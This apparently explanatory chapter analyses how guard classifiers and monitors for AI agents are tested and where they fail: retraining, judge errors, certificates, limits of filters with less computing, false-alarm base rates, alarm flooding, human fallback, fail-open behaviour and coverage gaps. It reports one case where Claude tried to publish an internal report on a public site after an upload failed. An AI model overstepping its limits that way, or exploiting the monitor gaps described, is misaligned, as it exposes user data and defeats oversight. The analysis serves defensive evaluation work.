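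### Retraining on the guard's own mistakes

Hardening a guard usually means repeating three steps. Testers find attacks that the guard misses, the developer retrains or otherwise changes the guard, and the testers try it on attacks that the developer has never seen. Without the last step, the developer couldn't tell whether the guard had learned to recognise new attacks or had only memorised the earlier ones.

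Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, automated much of this process. They work at the security company Palo Alto Networks and started with about 4,500 malicious prompts, of which they set aside 1,000 for testing. Their system, HASTE, then worked in rounds:

1. A language model wrote new variants of the remaining prompts.
2. The same model, GPT-4o, answered them, and a separate judge model scored how malicious each prompt and answer were.
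3. In some versions of the experiment, software altered the wording, spelling or format of the prompts.
4. A small open classifier from the company Protect AI sorted the results, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts.
5. Malicious prompts that the classifier had missed became starting material for the next round.

Before any retraining, the classifier's accuracy was 95.9%. It was still 93.5% after ten rounds of plain variants without recycled misses. But when each round started only from earlier misses and the software also reworded the prompts, accuracy fell to 37.0% after one round and 31.8% after ten.

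This fall must have come partly from the classifier flagging many harmless prompts, which the software had also reworded. If half of the test prompts were harmless, as Chen and colleagues describe, a classifier that missed every attack but raised no false alarms would still have an accuracy of 50%, rather than 31.8%.

They then retrained the classifier and tested it on the prompts they had set aside, where its original accuracy was 82.1%. After five rounds, the versions trained on recycled misses reached between 92.8% and 93.9%. The version trained on plain variants was at 81.1% after five rounds and took ten to reach 92.8%. But a version trained on reworded prompts, without recycled misses, also reached 93.9% after five rounds. Recycling misses clearly worked better than plain variants, but not better than rewording alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too easy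 to show a difference.

Overall accuracy also hides a trade-off. This table shows the share of prompts the classifier judged correctly before and after five rounds with a mix of original prompts and recycled misses.

| Prompts in the test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70.4% | 90.3% |
| Harmless, altered by software | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| Role-play attacks | 97.6% | 98.0% |
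| Role-play attacks, altered by software | 98.4% | 88.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The original classifier flagged 72.4% of the altered harmless prompts, so it probably caught many altered attacks because they looked odd. Retraining taught it that odd text is often harmless. As a result, the retrained classifier missed 11.8% of altered role-play attacks, up from 1.6%.

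The experiment also didn't test an attacker who adapts to a retrained classifier. Every search for misses targeted the original classifier, so the results don't show how quickly the same search would find new misses after retraining.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research followed the same three steps with the guard in Claude Code's auto mode, in a two-week pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the guard, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

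The new guard caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how good the guard already was. If m is the old miss rate, f the share of old misses that the new guard catches, and r the share of old catches that it loses, the new miss rate is

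m′ = (1 − f) × m + r × (1 − m)

If the old guard also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, then with f = 0.5 and r = 0.02, m′ is 0.060 + 0.018, or about 7.8%. But with the same f and r, the miss rate of a guard that missed only 2% of attacks would rise to about 3%. The break-even miss rate is m = r / (f + r), or about 3.8%. Developers therefore have to check more carefully what each change breaks as a guard improves.

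This is better evidence of general improvement than a retest on only the shared attacks, since Anthropic couldn't tune the guard to the unseen ones. But the unseen attacks were a fixed set, and an attacker who knew about the changes could design new attacks to get around them. Anthropic didn't report how the changes affected false alarms in this test. Anthropic also says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

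### Tests with known answers

Developers of network intrusion detectors had tools for finding out what a change had broken. *A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Juan, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes one called idsprobe. It took a recording of ordinary web traffic containing a known piece of text and made many copies, each altered in a controlled way. For example, some copies split the text across fragments, and others included a second version of the same data. idsprobe then ran a detector on every copy and compared the detector's reports with those for the original.

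The recordings didn't have to contain an attack, because the test measured whether the detector could still find the known text and whether it detected when traffic had become ambiguous. This separated faults in how the detector processed traffic from gaps in its list of attacks.

Juan and colleagues produced 196 test recordings from five originals and ran them through Bro and Snort. The two found the text about equally well, but Snort missed some conflicting data and raised 60 alarms about connection endings that weren't ambiguous. A newer release of Snort fixed those false alarms, but its rewritten reassembly code didn't report another inconsistency that the old release had flagged.

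They also ran the detectors on 24 hours of real traffic, set to report only unusual or possibly evasive packets. Bro made 26,509 reports, the older Snort 228,640 and the newer Snort 8,305. The three gave similar counts of connections that carried data in their opening packet (460, 458 and 461), but most of their other counts differed. Nobody knew in advance what the detectors should have reported, so the totals alone can't show which was best.

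An operator can build similar tests for a guard when a change clearly doesn't affect the meaning. For example, the verdict shouldn't depend on whether an accented letter is stored as one character or as a plain letter plus a combining accent. But attackers usually change the wording, and a reworded request may no longer ask for the same thing, so someone has to decide whether each variant is still harmful. When there are thousands of variants, researchers usually use a judge model for this, as Chen and colleagues did.

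### When the judge is wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people. The researchers used five attack methods on four open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. One judge selected the replies that looked harmful, and people then rated about 6,600 of them on a scale from refusal to full compliance. The researchers then gave the replies to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and a classifier made for the benchmark.

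On a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful according to human ratings, the four judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For example, when JailJudge scored replies from Llama 3.1, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Guessing would achieve 50%.

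Combining the judges didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

The test was much harder than ordinary use. The judge that selected the replies had already misclassified every harmless one as harmful, and the plain refusals that make up most replies were largely absent. The judges would have scored far better on a complete set. But researchers rely on judges to classify these difficult replies when they count successful attacks, and two of the four judges, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3, are also guard models.

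Mistakes of this kind can make an attack look better than it is. To correct for them, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 30%, and another has 60% and 80%, their corrected rates are 27% and 48%, so the second attack is stronger despite its lower reported rate. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

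That attack sends many versions of each request and counts as a success if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction e of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the model never does anything harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 30% with one flagged reply to 83% with five.

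A judge can also miss harmful replies, which would make a guard look safer than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't show how often this happens, because people rated only replies that a judge had flagged. It also contradicts itself on how many of the rated replies were harmful, giving 1,437 as 78% of the total when that number is 22%.

These findings also affect HASTE, because Chen and colleagues used JailJudge to score their prompts. They used it on replies from GPT-4o, which wasn't among the four models in the study, so its accuracy there may have been different. Still, some of the prompts that the classifier missed may not have been effective attacks.

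### What a formal certificate covers

A test covers only the attacks that someone tried, however accurate the judge is, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every member of an infinite set. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for such proofs about guard classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, to recognise toxic text.

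Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x. It then computes a score in the same way as Anthropic's linear probe, so a higher z means a higher score:

z = w · x + b

The method applies only to this last step. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 texts known to be toxic through each classifier, recorded the list of numbers for each, and drew a box around the resulting points. If l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values of the i-th number in the box, the lowest possible z is

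z_min = Σ min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b

If this lowest value gives a score above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box, including points for texts that nobody has written yet. The calculation is exact and takes very little computing.

Every box failed, for all three classifiers. They also tried drawing several smaller boxes around clusters of points, and those failed too.

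A failed box doesn't prove that an attack exists. Suppose a classifier uses only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and the toxic texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the classifier flags them. But the box around them includes the corner (1, 4), where z is −2 and the score is 0.12. There may be no text at that corner, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn such a point back into text to find out.

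They did find that some of the original toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds, so the classifiers had real failures. But ordinary testing also finds these failures, and a box drawn around all the points has to fail if the classifier misses even one of them.

The other method they tried gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail. It fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculates how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. They tested a balanced threshold and a lower one, chosen so that the classifier caught every toxic text in a small test.

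| Classifier | Accuracy on 200 test texts, balanced threshold | Fitted distribution above balanced threshold | Fitted distribution above lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 90% | 98% |
| BERT | 90.0% | 55% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 98.5% | 80% | 80% |

Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100% but reduced its accuracy to 70.5%, because it flagged many more harmless texts. For Llama 3.1 the two thresholds were the same. The least accurate classifier had the highest coverage at the balanced threshold, so coverage doesn't measure accuracy. Coverage also depends on how well the bell shapes fit the points. For Llama 3.1, Kezins and colleagues had to use a simpler shape, because fitting the full one would have required far more examples.

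Even a box that passed would give limited protection against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker could look for a toxic text whose numbers fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Ruling that out would require a proof about the whole classifier and a mathematical definition of toxic text, and nobody has either.

### A guard with less computing power than its model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit that applies however well developers train a guard. Their theorem concerns computing time, unlike the one in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which concerned policies that no program can always decide correctly. Computing time is always a constraint for a guard because operators want it to run with much less computation than the model it protects.

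Their theorem covers prompt filters that can learn by sending prompts to the model and observing the results, but can't read its internal workings while in use. Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. The theorem states that there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts, for which both of these hold:

- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
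- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

For any such filter, then,

Pr(block | adversarial) ≈ Pr(block | innocent)

A filter's recall on these adversarial prompts is therefore about the same as its false-positive rate. If it blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it catches about 1% of the adversarial ones, and it can catch more only by blocking more innocent prompts. Changing the threshold or retraining on past attacks doesn't alter this.

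The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any model in use is like this. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts, in which attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary guards fail.

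The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. Cryptographers believe they exist but haven't proved it. The original design, from 1996, relies on a calculation with the product of two large primes that seems impossible to speed up without knowing the primes. A quantum computer could break it. Designs from 2025 rely on a version of "learning with errors", a problem about noisy equations that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. The theorem needs only some secure puzzle to exist, so breaking one design wouldn't refute it.

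Ball and colleagues also proved versions that don't need time-lock puzzles. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result holds under a weaker and more widely accepted assumption, even for filters with much more computing time. For a single adversarial prompt, it holds without any unproven assumption. This setting is much less realistic, though, because the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

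Checking the output instead doesn't always avoid the problem. They used time-lock puzzles again to prove that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. This result matters only where harm is hard to recognise from the text itself, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear later. A filter can look for harm that is plain from the output.

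The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a guard with as much computing power as the model. But such a guard would cost about as much to run as the model, and Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to make sure the guard itself was safe. The theorem's limit on faster filters also doesn't apply to an activation probe, even though the probe needs very little computing of its own, because it reads results the guarded model has already computed. This doesn't show that a probe would recognise a harmful request in those results.

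## False alarms, overload and what happens when the guard stops

Harmless items usually far outnumber attacks, so even an accurate guard can be wrong about most of the items it flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test. Suppose the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 1% of the healthy, or about 10,000 people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

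The same calculation applies to any alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of items that are attacks. The numerator counts the alarms that attacks cause, and the denominator counts all alarms.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The computers produced a million log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events were intrusions, so p was 2 in 100,000.

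| Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions barely changes the share of alarms that are false, while a hundredfold increase in the false alarm rate f makes almost all of them false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. In the published tests Axelsson compared, a few detectors came close to 1 false alarm in 100,000 events, but several had rates ten to a thousand times higher. Axelsson acknowledged guessing the number of intrusions. A site under heavier attack could tolerate a higher f.

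### How many of a guard model's alarms are real

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 83% of overeager actions and 0.4% of harmless ones in Anthropic's tests. To use the formula, we also need p, the share of actions that are dangerous. For illustration, we assume it is one in 10,000.

In a million actions, 100 would then be dangerous. The guard would block 83 of them along with about 4,000 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. If f were 0.05%, the guard would raise about 500 false alarms, and 14% of its alarms would be real. (Anthropic's probe and classifier for dangerous chemistry and biology flagged 0.05% of queries, but that is a different guard with different traffic.) Perfect recall would help much less, raising the share of real alarms only from 2.0% to 2.4% if f stayed at 0.4%.

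The answer depends heavily on the assumed p.

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Real alarms if f = 0.4% | Real alarms if f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.17% |

The same guard can therefore seem reliable to a customer whose agents often overstep and useless to one whose agents rarely do. When p is 1 in 10,000, f would have to be about 1 in 12,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

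A second check helps because the first one raises the base rate of dangerous actions. Auto mode's quick first stage would flag about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions, along with about 85,000 harmless ones. About one in 900 actions reaching the second stage would be dangerous, instead of one in 10,000. The second stage still has to clear nearly all the actions it receives, which is why Anthropic has it reason before it answers.

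### Alarms that people stop believing

How much it matters that only 2% of alarms are real depends on who has to deal with the false ones. Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate half of all alarms being false, but knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships suggested that most would have lost faith in the device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson also cited a 1948 source for the security lore that an intruder should tackle a building's alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

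Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately, a tactic security engineers call alarm flooding. Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers who made a detector report false information could distract staff from the real attack, or lead them to blame someone else for it. A stream of meaningless events could also fill the detector's disk, leaving no room to record real ones. If the detector responded to attacks by adding filters to a router, fake attacks could use up the router's space for filters.

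These attacks can work without lowering a detector's recall. The detector may report the real attack correctly, but the report is one of thousands that nobody has time to read. Tests of recall alone would not reveal the problem.

### What happens after a flag

Companies that run guards try to resolve most flags with software before involving a person. One option is to escalate a flag to a more careful check, as cascades do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such layers for monitoring the company's own agents: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

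Another option is to let the agent try again. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

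Retries make false alarms much less disruptive. Anthropic points out that a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. In a session of 200 harmless tool calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, if the errors were independent. With retries, each false alarm usually leads to only one extra attempt. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, but it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

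A guard can also let material through with a warning, as auto mode does with possible prompt injections, so that the agent can still read a useful page after a false alarm.

But retrying also gives an agent set on a harmful result several chances to find an action that the guard will approve. Claude Code's auto mode therefore stops and hands over to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change these numbers, and approving the action in question turns auto mode back on. Codex has a similar limit.

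If false alarms were independent, they would almost never trigger the first limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given harmless actions all cause false alarms is about 1 in 16 million, and reaching twenty denials would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But false alarms tend to cluster. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the guard lacks information about the user's infrastructure. If it hasn't been told that a server belongs to the user's company, it may block every attempt to send data there.

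Some sessions, such as those run overnight from a script, have no user to ask. At launch, auto mode ended these sessions when they reached a limit. Later documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it removes the limit on how often the agent can try. Each new attempt still needs the guard's approval.

### How good the human fallback is

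Handing over to a person helps only if that person catches the problem the guard flagged. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier post gave 93%. The company suspects that many users click through without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. A better test is to give people a command they clearly should reject.

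Anthropic studied its own product with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

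Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The counts of commands that both blocked and that both allowed follow from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the guard missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person is a weaker second layer than the testers' overall rejection rate of 13.6% suggests.

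Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline fits what Axelsson expected of a security officer who gets too many alarms.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and it doesn't measure how many harmless commands each would have stopped.

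Data from real use also support this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for ordinary use.

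None of this evidence directly measures the fallback in auto mode. A user who gets a prompt only after three denials has seen far fewer prompts than the testers had, and has a reason to be suspicious. That user might do better than 17%, but nobody in the study was in that position. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones, although many of those plans may simply have been unwanted.

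When Anthropic launched auto mode, it said that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When no verdict arrives

The terms fail-open and fail-closed come mostly from firewalls, which control access to a network. As Ptacek and Newsham explain, when a fail-open firewall crashes, the network keeps running unprotected, so an attacker who can crash the firewall can bypass it. A good firewall fails closed, cutting off the network when it crashes. Passive intrusion detectors could not fail closed, because they only watched traffic and did not control it.

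A detector can stop because of a bug or because it runs out of resources. Ptacek and Newsham thought vendors could quickly fix a bug that crashed a detector, although finding all such bugs would take painstaking audits. Overload was harder to prevent. A detector has to follow the traffic of every machine it protects, so it runs out of processing time or memory before they do. It may also keep running but miss some traffic. When it falls behind, the buffer of packets awaiting inspection fills up, and the operating system discards new ones before the detector can read them.

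The normalizer that Handley and colleagues designed sits in the path of the traffic, so it can fail closed. When it is almost out of memory, it can drop only the connections that don't seem to be making progress. This works because an attacker can't easily fake many active connections without help from a machine inside the site. Overloading the processor slows the normalizer down but doesn't make it forward packets unchecked. In one stress test, Handley and colleagues cut the traffic into tiny fragments and shuffled them. Shuffling them over longer stretches reduced the speed from about 300,000 fragments a second to 145,000.

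Handley and colleagues warned that if the normalizer fails closed, an attacker could use up its memory to make it drop a site's legitimate connections. They designed the normalizer to protect itself and the detector from such attacks, but not the machines behind it. An operator who chooses to fail closed therefore accepts some lost service to avoid letting attacks through.

A guard model's operator must also choose whether the system fails open or closed. Suppose a guard returns no verdict for one action in 1,000, and otherwise has auto mode's error rates. If the system fails closed, the share of harmless actions it blocks rises from 0.4% to about 0.5%. If it fails open, the share of dangerous actions that get through rises only from 17% to about 17.1%. Failing open therefore adds little risk if outages are unrelated to attacks, but an attacker who can cause or recognise an outage faces no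 guard while it lasts.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies an action if the company's server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn. It also blocks an action if it can't interpret the guard's answer. If the server doesn't offer reviews for a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a guard model instead.

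The check on a subagent's finished work fails open. If the guard is unavailable, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note telling it to verify the work. The guard should already have reviewed each of the subagent's actions, which reduces the risk. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session falls back to manual mode, where the user approves actions. How much protection this gives depends on the user, so it is neither failing open nor failing closed.

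A program can also treat a missing verdict as a clean result, for example if it ignores Model Armor's notice that a filter skipped a text because it was too long. The system then fails open, even though the operator didn't choose that behavior.

### Actions the guard never checks

A guard that runs perfectly gives no protection where nobody has connected it. Coverage is therefore part of availability. If a guard checks a fraction c of dangerous actions and catches a fraction r of those, it catches

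c × r

of the total. With c at 75% and r at 83%, that is 62%. Raising recall to 90% would bring the total to about 68%, while checking the remaining quarter would bring it to 83%.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. That August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans and stopped charging Claude Code users on those plans for the computing the guard uses. Both changes gave people less reason to work without the guard, though neither made it more accurate.

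Companies can also leave gaps in their own monitoring. In October 2026, evaluators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents had not covered some training runs when their review began; OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). Anthropic's classifiers were also off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

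A guard can also stop enforcing a limit the user set partway through a session, if the software condenses a long conversation and leaves that limit out. Anthropic warns that this can happen in auto mode to an instruction such as "don't push". For a firm guarantee, it recommends a fixed rule that denies the action, which stays in force however long the conversation gets.
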